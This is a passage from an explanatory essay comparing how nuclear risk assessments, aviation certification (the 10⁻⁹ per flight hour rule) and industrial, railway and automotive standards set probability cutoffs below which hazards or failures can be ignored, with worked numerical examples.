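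For many of the remaining hazards, they made a bounding estimate. For satellites, they assumed that the 150 tons of space debris re-entering the atmosphere each year destroy one square kilometre of the Earth's surface. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so the chance of debris hitting the site is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. This crude assumption clearly overestimates the risk, and the result is still far below any cutoff in use.

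Four families of hazards survived: earthquakes, external flooding, loss of off-site power and loss of the main source of cooling water.

### The numerical tests

American analysts take their criteria from a PRA standard published jointly by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. It lets them drop a hazard if a demonstrably conservative analysis meets either of two numerical tests:

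- The hazard's contribution to core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁶ per year.
- The hazard event for which the plant was designed has a frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year, and the probability of core damage given that event is below 0.1.

Analysts can also rely on the criteria in the NRC's Standard Review Plan. They must walk around the plant and its surroundings to confirm the reasons for excluding a hazard.

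A hazard can pass the second numerical test and fail the first, even though their limits match (10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶). The second test uses the probability of core damage at the design level, and a larger event may do much more damage. Suppose floods exceed a plant's design level with a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and a flood at that level has a 5% chance of causing core damage. The hazard passes the second test. But if floods two metres higher have a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year and always cause core damage, they contribute twice what the first test allows. The second test is therefore safe only if the plant has a good margin above its design level, with no cliff edge just beyond it.

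### A worked example: solar storms

A solar storm induces currents in long transmission lines, which can damage transformers and black out the grid. In *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) estimate the resulting risk for new reactors. They work for Westinghouse, which sells one such reactor, the AP1000.

They ignore small storms. For storms stronger than the one that blacked out Quebec in March 1989, they use a published frequency of 1.961 × 10⁻² per year, or about once in 51 years. They assume that such a storm cuts off grid power for a long time, and that the probability of core damage is then about 10⁻⁶ or less:

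1.961 × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year

The analysis treats storms larger than any on record separately. Four centuries of sunspot observations contain no sign of one, so it counts half an event in 400 years, a standard statistical method for a record with no events, which gives a frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻³ per year. With the same core damage probability, these storms add about 10⁻⁹, for a total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, about a fiftieth of the 10⁻⁶ cutoff.

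The result depends on the assumption that a storm in the first group does nothing worse than cut off grid power. Fiely and colleagues support this assumption by noting that no nuclear plant lost off-site power because of the 1989 storm. But their estimate is for storms stronger than that one, so the evidence comes from the mildest end of the range. They also mention that solar storms may disturb digital control systems, which are more common in new plants. If one storm in 20,000 did enough additional damage to melt the core, the contribution would reach 10⁻⁶ per year.

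For the largest storms, Fiely and colleagues assume damage to control systems but keep the core damage probability at 10⁻⁶. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020), commissioned by Britain's nuclear regulator, suggests how much such damage could matter. In its simplified model of a pressurized water reactor, the probability of core damage is 9 × 10⁻⁶ after a loss of off-site power, 6 × 10⁻³ if the main control room is also unavailable, and 1 if the diesel generators fail too. The AP1000 relies on passive cooling and should do much better, but Fiely and colleagues give too little justification for using the same probability with and without working controls.

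The Belgian analysts assumed that a solar storm like the one in 1859, the strongest on record, occurs once in 150 years, and judged that it had a one-in-ten chance of severely affecting Belgian plants. They estimated a core damage frequency of around 10⁻⁷ per year, which implies a core damage probability of roughly 10⁻⁴ for a severely affected plant, a hundred times the Westinghouse figure. The two studies' estimates differ far more on what happens inside the plant than on the solar storm itself.

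### A lower cutoff for safer reactors

The 10⁻⁶ cutoff appears to come from a total core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the highest level at which the NRC accepts risk estimates as support for voluntary changes to a plant. A hazard below the cutoff adds less than 1% to that total. But in a new reactor with an estimated core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year from internal events, a hazard just below the cutoff could nearly double the reactor's total.

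For this reason, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (2020) has analysts adjust the screening value to the plant's baseline risk. According to Fiely and colleagues, the first test for such a reactor becomes 10⁻⁸ per year, and the second becomes a hazard frequency below 10⁻⁷ with a core damage probability below 0.1. Analysts could then no longer screen out solar storms, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, without a more detailed analysis.

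Screening out meteorites raises the same problem. In 2014 Lin wrote that analysts could screen them out as too rare. Fiely and colleagues estimate about 6 × 10⁻⁸ damaging impacts per year at any one site, which is low enough to screen out under the old test but not the new one. About half of that comes from objects 25 to 50 metres across. Golovchuk and Van Opstal based their calculation on a 100-metre object, and their inputs give only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The minimum size an analyst treats as dangerous can therefore determine whether meteorites stay in the model.

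Fiely and colleagues think the extra work does little for public safety, and they suggest three changes:

1. Compare each hazard with the plant's total risk from all hazards. For the AP1000, which has a total of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, the cutoff would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and solar storms would still narrowly fail.
2. Stop refining the frequency of events that would destroy the plant however well it was designed, because designers can learn nothing from them.
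3. Exclude events so destructive that a reactor accident would hardly add to the harm, such as the impact of an asteroid more than 1.5 km across.

The third suggestion is reasonable for its own example. The second is weaker, because a developer can choose another site even when no design would survive at the original site. Neither helps with solar storms, since engineers can protect transformers and control systems against them.

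### How national criteria differ

The Nuclear Energy Agency found that screening criteria vary widely between countries and that many of the documents that set them give no reason for the numbers they use.

| Source of the criterion | Quantity estimated for the hazard | Cutoff per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, PRA standard | Core damage frequency | 10⁻⁶ |
| ASAMPSA_E, a European research project | Fuel damage frequency | 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower |
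| Canada, existing reactors | Large release frequency | 10⁻⁷ |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage frequency | 10⁻⁹ |

An American PRA of an older plant can omit a hazard that contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year to core damage frequency, but a Swiss PRA must include it. The Canadian cutoff applies to a different quantity, but it would be about as strict as the American one if one core damage accident in ten led to a large release.

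Frazer-Nash Consultancy criticized the survey for presenting these cutoffs alongside design-basis criteria, such as Germany's 10⁻⁵ per year for earthquakes. Someone who mistook the German figure for a screening criterion would leave out all rarer, larger earthquakes, which analysts still have to consider.

The Nuclear Energy Agency also raised a possible argument for dropping very rare events. Reactor PRAs leave out wars and pandemics, which have happened every few decades or centuries, so including events at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per year might give a biased picture. But each further omission makes the total less complete, so this is a better argument for including war, especially after Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022.

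A more promising idea in the survey is to look for physical limits. For example, the amount of water vapour in the air limits how hard it can rain. An analyst with a reliable upper limit on flood size could rule out anything larger without estimating its frequency. However, the agency found little research on such limits, and Lin notes that they are very hard to identify for some hazards.

### The risk beyond the design basis

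Frazer-Nash Consultancy also estimated how much risk comes from natural hazards beyond the British design level of 10⁻⁴ per year. The pattern is clearest in its flood model.

| Flood height | Frequency per year | Probability of core damage | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 to 8.8 m | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 8.8 to 10 m | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.039 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
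| Above 10 m | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Floods within the design basis, up to about 7.6 metres, contribute nothing to the risk, so an analyst who stopped at that level would find no flood risk. The rarest band of floods accounts for 86% of the risk because core damage is certain in that band.

Earthquakes gave a similar result. Very little of the calculated risk came from earthquakes within the design basis, and most came from those rarer than 10⁻⁵ per year. The total risk was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. When the modellers weakened several buildings and systems, so that each had a 2% chance of failing in the design-basis earthquake, the total rose tenfold, and more than half of it came from earthquakes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per year.

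Lightning was an exception, with most of its risk at or below the 10⁻⁴ level, but its total risk was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The models are simplified, and many of the core damage probabilities are based on judgement. Frazer-Nash Consultancy concluded that 10⁻⁴ is a reasonable design level if regulators give equal weight to margins and cliff edges.

Grabaskas, Chen and Denning explain in *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events* (2022) why the risk from extreme events is difficult to estimate. As a hazard grows more severe, the probability that plant systems fail approaches one, so the frequency of the accident approaches the frequency of the hazard, which is the least certain number in the calculation. They explored a complementary method for earthquakes that depends less on that number. The analyst checks, with 95% confidence, that an accident sequence has at most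 a 5% chance of occurring in an earthquake 1.67 times as strong as the design earthquake.

### Truncating combinations of failures

Once the hazards are in the model, the software looks for minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures just large enough to cause the accident, so removing any one would prevent it. According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), a model of a whole plant may contain tens of thousands of individual failures and, even with a cutoff, produce hundreds of thousands of cut sets.

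The number of cut sets can grow very quickly with their size. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) analyses a system that shuts down a reactor. The analysts had no failure data, so they truncated by the number of failures in each cut set. Every cut set had at least four failures. The last two columns below show what the cut sets' probabilities would add up to if every failure had the same probability.

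| Failures in the cut set | Number of cut sets | Total if each failure is 1 in 1,000 | Total if each failure is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 468 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 85,320 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 1,098,864 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Larger combinations of failures hardly matter when components are reliable. With less reliable components, the five-failure combinations together are nearly twice as likely as the four-failure ones, although each is a hundred times less likely than a single four-failure combination. A truncation limit of 10⁻⁹ would discard all the five-failure combinations.

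#### The convergence test

To check that the truncation limit is low enough, analysts reduce it in steps until the total core damage frequency barely changes. In an example given in the American PRA standard, they stop when each tenfold reduction in the limit has changed the frequency by less than the one before, and the last change is below 5%. If successive tenfold reductions give 1.50, 1.80, 1.94 and 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ per year, the increases are 20%, 8% and 3%, and the analyst can stop.

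The test can fail if the cut sets cluster in probability. In the 1-in-100 example, lowering the limit from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ changes nothing, because no combination lies between the two limits. An analyst who stopped there would miss about two-thirds of the total. The failure probabilities of real components vary, which spreads the cut sets out and makes such a gap less likely. Still, *Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy, 2010) warns that no one can guarantee the accuracy of a truncated result. It describes a program that understates the risk about tenfold because it keeps a thousand cut sets at 10⁻⁹ and discards a million at 10⁻¹¹.

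A stable total may also be too high. Software usually approximates the total by adding the cut sets, which counts some outcomes more than once. Epstein and Rauzy give the example of a system that fails if any three of its six components fail, each with a probability of 0.1. Adding the cut sets gives 0.020, while the exact answer is 0.016. Truncation makes the total too low, and Weglian (2026) points out in *Cut Set Analysis* that analysts cannot tell when the error from double counting becomes larger than the error from truncation.

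Epstein and Rauzy compared the usual method with an exact one on the 181 accident sequences of a large nuclear model. They found that the usual method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases, but they cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from a single model.

#### A good total can hide a bad ranking

Analysts also use cut sets to find out which components matter most. In *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation*, Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009) argue that analysts need to re-examine a truncation method chosen to give an accurate core damage probability before using it for this purpose.

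Weglian's teaching example has six possible failures, A to F, and five cut sets: A alone, B with E, and three sets of three failures that each include C. His results are consistent with each failure having a probability of 1 in 100. Truncating at 10⁻⁵ removes the three larger sets and lowers the total by only 0.03%.

Now suppose engineers eliminate failure A and then take component C out of service for repair. With the full list, the repair raises the calculated probability of an accident from about 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. With the truncated list, the calculated probability doesn't change, because C is no longer in any cut set. Weglian advises analysts to run the model again with the component already failed instead of reusing the old list.

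Design improvements can also push cut sets below the limit. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), a new shutdown system reduced the number of cut sets above the 10⁻¹² limit from 3,590 to 3,474. If the other 116 cut sets fell below the limit, together they could add at most about 10⁻¹⁰ per year, which is negligible for that model.

#### Hazards that were never in the model

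The convergence test checks only how completely the software has solved the model. The NRC separates uncertainty about the model itself into uncertainty in its parameters, its assumptions and its completeness. Lowering the truncation limit reduces none of these, and a hazard missing from the model produces no cut sets at any limit.

Frazer-Nash Consultancy's estimates for earthquakes, floods and lightning add up to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If an analyst screened out floods, the total would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and lowering the truncation limit, even to zero, would not recover the missing 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

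## Aviation's "extremely improbable" threshold

An aircraft manufacturer has to show, usually by detailed analysis, that a failure that could destroy the aircraft has a probability no higher than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, aviation's best-known figure. A reactor analyst, by contrast, can leave a hazard out of the model because a rough estimate puts it below 10⁻⁶ per year.

In the United States, the requirement for large airliners is in 14 CFR 25.1309, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching rule, CS 25.1309. Both cover an aircraft's systems and equipment, such as its hydraulics, electrical power and flight controls.

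### Severity classes and their limits

The rules set limits for "failure conditions", which are states of the aircraft, such as a total loss of hydraulic power, that result from one or more failures or errors. Several combinations of failures may lead to the same condition, and the manufacturer has to count them all together against the limit.

The American regulation gives the limits only in words. The numbers are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply.

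| Class | Worst effects | Permitted probability | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

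"Extremely improbable" means that engineers do not expect the condition to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. "Extremely remote" allows for a few occurrences. The probability limits are approximate, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

Because the limits fall as severity rises, the expected harm stays roughly level. A hazardous condition that kills one person and occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour causes 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per hour, while a catastrophic one that kills 200 people and occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour causes 2 × 10⁻⁷. But within the catastrophic class, the same limit applies whether the accident would kill two people or 400.

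The boundary between the top two classes, hazardous and catastrophic, is also imprecise. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that published the current rule, describes a request from Canada's regulator to treat any failure that kills someone as catastrophic. The FAA refused, citing long-standing practice and consistency with Europe. It also withdrew a note that would have defined the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class as one, and it still lets manufacturers interpret the phrase according to the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

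### Where the figure comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and afterwards, starting with the certification of Concorde. Their reasoning had four steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, a rate of 10⁻⁷.
3. In a new design, all system-caused catastrophes together should be no more frequent than that.
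4. If an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each can have an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The regulators took the fourth step because they found it impractical to check the total directly, which would require a manufacturer to analyse every system numerically and add up the results. *AMJ 25.1309*, the earlier European guidance, admits that the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982.

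The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition and is used in place of a limit on the total. This works only if the assumed number of catastrophic conditions is about right. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just within the limit, would have a total of 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original target. Many conditions probably fall well below 10⁻⁹, which leaves some margin, but the rule does not require anyone to calculate the total.

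The accident rate used to derive the threshold is also out of date. In recent years the world's airlines have had roughly one fatal accident per ten million flight hours from all causes, so an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for system failures alone would now about equal the total rate. The FAA replies that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because the safety of systems in service remains acceptable. This is a fair defence of the whole certification process, which includes much more than the threshold, but it doesn't show that 10⁻⁹ is the right number.

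### The same figure for a larger fleet

A second justification comes from the definition of "extremely improbable." Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour then has an expected 0.01 occurrences in the life of the fleet, so engineers can reasonably say they do not expect it to happen.

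Modern fleets can be much larger. Boeing has delivered more than 10,000 aircraft in the 737 family, and Airbus more than 10,000 in the A320 family, although both families include several versions with different systems. The table uses the same flying hours per aircraft as before.

| Aircraft of the type | Lifetime fleet hours | Chance that one condition at the limit occurs | Expected catastrophes from 100 such conditions |
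|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁷ | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10⁸ | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10⁹ | 63% | 100 |

The last column shows the worst case, in which every condition is exactly at the limit. But over 10⁹ hours, even a single condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour is more likely than not to occur, so it would meet the numerical limit but contradict the definition. To keep the chance of it occurring at 1%, the manufacturer would have to show a probability of 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

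The FAA asks for convincing evidence that the condition will not occur in the life of all aircraft under the type certificate, and it calls its numerical limits guidelines. It could therefore demand more of a manufacturer that expects to sell 10,000 aircraft. But its table does not adjust the limits for fleet size, and nobody knows at certification how many aircraft a manufacturer will sell.

### How it differs from a nuclear screening value

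Aviation's limit looks stricter than it is because it is stated per flight hour rather than per year. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, 10⁻⁹ per hour is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, three times the American nuclear screening value. The main difference between the two figures is what the analyst has to do under each.

Nuclear analysts may screen out a hazard without estimating its consequences, but aviation engineers begin with the consequences. They work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft, such as braking or warning of a stall, failed or malfunctioned. They then assign each failure a severity class without considering its probability. Any loss of a function that would destroy the aircraft is a catastrophic failure condition, even if everyone involved thinks it will never happen.

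A condition's class determines how much analysis it needs. For a minor condition, a review of the design and installation is usually enough. A catastrophic condition normally needs a detailed safety analysis, both numerical and qualitative, to establish that it is rare. The FAA may accept engineering judgement alone for a simple, conventional system with a good service record. By contrast, a nuclear hazard gets less analysis if it looks rare.

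The FAA generally does not accept a calculated result below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient by itself, and an applicant can't rely on the number if experience indicates that the condition can occur. After battery failures on the Boeing 787, American accident investigators asked the FAA to make sure that applicants justify their assumptions about new technology. If an applicant cannot validate a critical assumption, the circular now calls for extra conservatism or evidence that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption.

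The probabilities used in these calculations can vary a great deal. For the chance that a flight needs its stall warning, the circular lists an older value of 10⁻² per flight and a newer one of 4 × 10⁻⁶, from research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. If a manufacturer multiplies this chance by the chance that the warning fails, using the newer value allows the warning system to be 2,500 times as likely to fail and still meet the same limit.

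Once the analysis is complete, 10⁻⁹ acts as a cutoff. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA told designers to assume that further failures would follow a first one, unless the combination was extremely improbable. The current rule for flight controls similarly requires an aircraft to survive every combination of failures that the applicant has not shown to be extremely improbable. Designers need not protect against combinations that have been shown to be extremely improbable, so an overlooked common cause could leave the aircraft unprotected.

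The 2024 rule extended this use of the figure to thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Manufacturers previously had to show that the aircraft would stay controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. They may now show instead that this is extremely improbable, which the FAA had already accepted case by case for many models. Air Tech Consulting objected, citing three recent incidents. The FAA answered that no reverser had deployed in any of them and that they did not show the approach to be inadequate.

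### No single failure, however improbable

The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophic failure condition. Suppose the failure of one valve would destroy the aircraft, and the manufacturer could show that the valve fails only once in 10¹² flight hours. That rate is a thousand times below the limit, but the design would still break the rule, and the manufacturer would have to add a second valve or some other protection.

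This requirement makes the safety case depend less on probabilities too small for any test to confirm. Records from aircraft in service can support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each of two valves. If the valves are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰.

The calculation depends on the assumption that failures are independent, and the FAA requires the applicant to prove it. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent of each other. Under this definition, the parachute club from the first section could count its main and reserve chutes as two protections only if it could show that one careless packer would not spoil both.

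The circular describes three kinds of study for finding shared causes. A zonal analysis covers equipment installed close together, such as a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto electronics. A particular risk analysis follows the effects of one outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning. A common mode analysis checks for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect supposedly independent parts.

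The FAA says it inadvertently removed the requirement from the general systems rule in 1970. Manufacturers kept following the requirement and the FAA kept it in its guidance, but the agency did not restore it to the rule until 2024.

A companion rule, also new in 2024, covers system failures that change the loads on an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator asked the FAA to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing supported including single failures regardless of probability. The FAA kept them in the rule, saying that excluding them would reduce safety.

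Under one exception, an applicant may disregard a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen. The FAA forbids using probabilities to make this judgement. The exception closely resembles the old nuclear practice of calling an accident "not credible", so Farmer's 1967 objection also applies to it. The circular also allows some systems without a backup when they protect against a rare event. For example, a fire breaks out in a cargo compartment on about one flight in 25 million, so a fire protection system there can be acceptable if its loss meets the standard for a major failure condition.

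### Averaging and hidden faults

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to the average probability per flight hour. Engineers calculate this average by dividing the number of occurrences expected over the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Some flights can therefore be far more dangerous than the average.

Suppose that one flight in 1,000 takes off with a hidden fault in a backup system. On those flights, a further failure would cause a catastrophe, and its probability is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the other flights run no risk from this condition, the average is

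(1/1,000) × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The design meets the limit, although people on the affected flights face a thousand times the average risk.

The extra risk on flights with the fault is avoidable, because an airline could repair the fault if it knew about it. There is still a reasonable argument for considering only the average risk. Passengers do not know which flights have the fault, so they accept the average risk when they buy a ticket, and the expected number of accidents is the same however the risk is spread. But the average depends on two estimates. If inspections miss the fault more often than the analyst assumed, and one flight in 50 has it, the average rises to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

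In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, killing all 223 people aboard. The FAA attributes the accident to a hidden failure combined with an active one. It later required a third lock on the reverser, so that the same accident would take three failures instead of two.

Averaging can also understate a risk that is present for only part of a flight. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight. Dividing by the flight time on a ten-hour flight would give 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. For conditions of this kind, the FAA has the applicant divide by one hour whatever the length of the flight, so the result is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the design does not meet the limit.

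#### The 2024 rule on latent failures

In August 2024, the FAA published its new rule on latent failures, its term for hidden faults. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden. A latent failure is significant if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more other failures or events.

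Stricter requirements apply when just two failures would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The average must still meet 10⁻⁹, and the manufacturer must also show that:

- it is impractical to make the system more fault-tolerant;
- once the hidden fault is present, the remaining probability of a catastrophe is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour; and
- the probability that the hidden fault is present is no more than 1 in 1,000. If several hidden faults could combine with the same active failure, this limit applies to their sum.

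The table applies the two numerical limits to the example above and to two cases that the FAA works through in its circular.

| Case | Probability that the hidden fault is present | Risk per hour with the fault present | Average risk per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Within both limits |
| FAA case, checked every 1,000 hours | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fault hidden too often |
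| FAA case, checked every 10 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Remaining risk too high |

Both FAA cases fail even though their average risk is lower than in the example above. In the case with checks every 1,000 hours, the manufacturer could comply by having mechanics check the part every 250 hours, which would reduce the probability of a hidden fault to 1 in 1,000. More frequent checks would not help in the other case, because they do not change the risk once the fault is present. The manufacturer would need a more reliable part or another layer of protection.

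The rule therefore only limits the risk that averaging can conceal. One flight in 1,000 may still carry a thousand times the average risk if the manufacturer can show that further protection is impractical. If the hidden fault is rarer, the risk on an affected flight may reach 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the general limit.

The two numerical limits also do not cover catastrophes that require three failures. In another of the FAA's cases, two of the three failures can stay hidden, one for up to 100 hours and the other for up to 1,000. An aircraft with both faults is one failure away from a catastrophe, as is an aircraft with one hidden fault in a two-failure system. But the probability that both faults are present is only 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the general duty to minimize hidden faults may still apply.

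The FAA originally proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for all significant latent failures. The avionics manufacturer Garmin and others objected that this could be burdensome even for systems with several further layers of protection. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance, as one way for a manufacturer to show that it has minimized a latent failure. It also exempted systems that would still meet the probability limits if the latent failure were already present.

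EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* (2014) had already proposed common criteria for all critical systems, and EASA added them to its rules in January 2020. The FAA expected little extra cost because manufacturers who sell in both markets already had to meet the European criteria. The American rule took effect for new designs in September 2024 and will also apply to some major changes to older ones, but it does not require airlines to modify aircraft already in service. The FAA appears not to have amended section 25.1309 since then.

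### Risks outside the number

The British derivation assigned only a tenth of severe accidents to aircraft systems, so the 10⁻⁹ figure does not cover the rest. It also leaves out some risks within those systems.

Software is the most important of these. A program does not wear out, and if it contains an error, it misbehaves whenever the triggering conditions arise. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures and does not expect a failure rate for errors. Instead, it relies on development assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. EASA revised its guidance on the subject in *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023).

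The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous the development has to be. The industry's software standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A to E, with Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition. At that level, for example, testers have to show that each condition in a decision in the program can change that decision's outcome on its own. This work finds many errors, but it doesn't produce a probability to add to the hardware calculation. Duplicating a computer also doesn't protect against an error in a program that both computers run.

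The calculation also mostly leaves out errors by pilots and mechanics, because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate them numerically. If a warning is easy to recognize and the required response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. It may also assume that mechanics carry out reasonable tasks as scheduled, although the applicant has to consider foreseeable mistakes. A crash in January 2000 showed the risk of relying on maintenance. A badly lubricated part in the tail of an Alaska Airlines aircraft wore out and failed in flight, killing all 88 people aboard. The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to include the maintenance tasks their safety analysis depends on in the aircraft's mandatory limitations.

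The systems analysis excludes several kinds of physical failure that other rules cover, including damage from fragments of a burst engine. The wings and fuselage, which have no backup, must meet strength and fatigue requirements instead. The analysis also excludes sabotage.

Some exclusions exist because nobody can estimate the probability well enough. Manufacturers generally could not show that a flight control jam was extremely improbable, except in the short time just before landing. The FAA now has them assume that a jam has happened and show that the aircraft can still land safely. For jams immediately before touchdown, when there is no time to recover, they must instead reduce the risk as far as is practical. The FAA also could not define evacuation scenarios with usable probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for evacuation slides and emergency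 lighting.

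## Events labelled "incredible" in other industries

An aircraft manufacturer normally has to analyse a failure in detail before it can treat the failure as "extremely improbable". Standards for factories, railways and cars use a stronger word, "incredible", for events that engineers may assume will not happen. Some of these standards do not define the word numerically, so analysts decide what it covers.

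### The bottom row of a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with frequency labels down the side and consequence labels across the top. A team finds the row and column for a hazard, and the cell gives its risk class. A well-known example appears in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of part 5 of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

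| Frequency | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | II | I | I | I |
| Probable | III | II | I | I |
| Occasional | III | III | II | I |
| Remote | IV | III | III | II |
| Improbable | IV | IV | III | III |
| Incredible | IV | IV | IV | IV |

Class I risks are intolerable. A class II risk is tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. A class III risk is tolerable if reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth. Class IV risks are negligible. The bottom row is the only one where the class does not depend on the consequences.

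IEC leaves the numbers to each industry and offers the table as an example. The second edition, IEC (2010), still includes a similar example. A widely copied version defines "improbable" as between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per year and "incredible" as below 10⁻⁷ per year.

Suppose a tank of toxic gas stands near a town, and a rupture would kill 2,000 people. The owner's engineers estimate the frequency of a rupture at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. That is improbable, so the risk is in class III, and the owner has to compare the cost of further protection with its benefit. Over 30 years, the expected number of deaths is

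1.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 2,000 × 30 = 0.009

At $10 million per death avoided, preventing nearly all ruptures is worth about $90,000. If a $40,000 valve would do that, the owner should fit it.

If a consultant revises the estimate to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, the tank moves down one row, to "incredible" and class IV. The valve is still worth about $54,000, more than it costs, but the owner no longer has to do the calculation. IEC asks only that the owner remain vigilant and make sure the risk stays this low.

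For a tank that could kill only five people, the valve would be worth about $225 even at the higher estimate, so skipping the calculation would do no harm. The matrix treats the two tanks alike because it sets no upper limit on "catastrophic".

The label can also determine whether a plant has a protection system. In IEC's method, the team first looks up the risk class of the hazard without protection, and class III or IV is already tolerable. Otherwise, the team divides the tolerable frequency by the unprotected one to find how often the protection system may fail. If the tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁶ per year and the unprotected one is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, the system may fail on 2 demands in 1,000. IEC does not let engineers claim that a single electronic system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but it sets no comparable limit when a team labels the failure of a corroded tank wall incredible.

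The railway standard EN 50126 used the same six frequency labels in its 1999 edition. Engineers could assume that a hazard labelled "incredible" would not occur, and the standard classed its risk as negligible even if the consequences were catastrophic. The 2017 edition changed the label to "highly improbable".

Railway engineers have pointed out that a fault's frequency category depends on the level at which a team applies the risk matrix. The same brake fault may be "occasional" across a national fleet, "remote" for one train and "incredible" for one valve. The team also has to decide whether the category refers to the fault or to the accident that might follow, which is rarer.

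### Driving situations that need no safety level

ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses "incredible" differently (ISO, 2018). The word describes how often a vehicle is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs.

Analysts score each hazardous event for severity, exposure to the situation, and controllability, which is how likely people are to be able to avoid the harm. The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The table shows the result for a potentially fatal fault that fewer than 90% of drivers could control.

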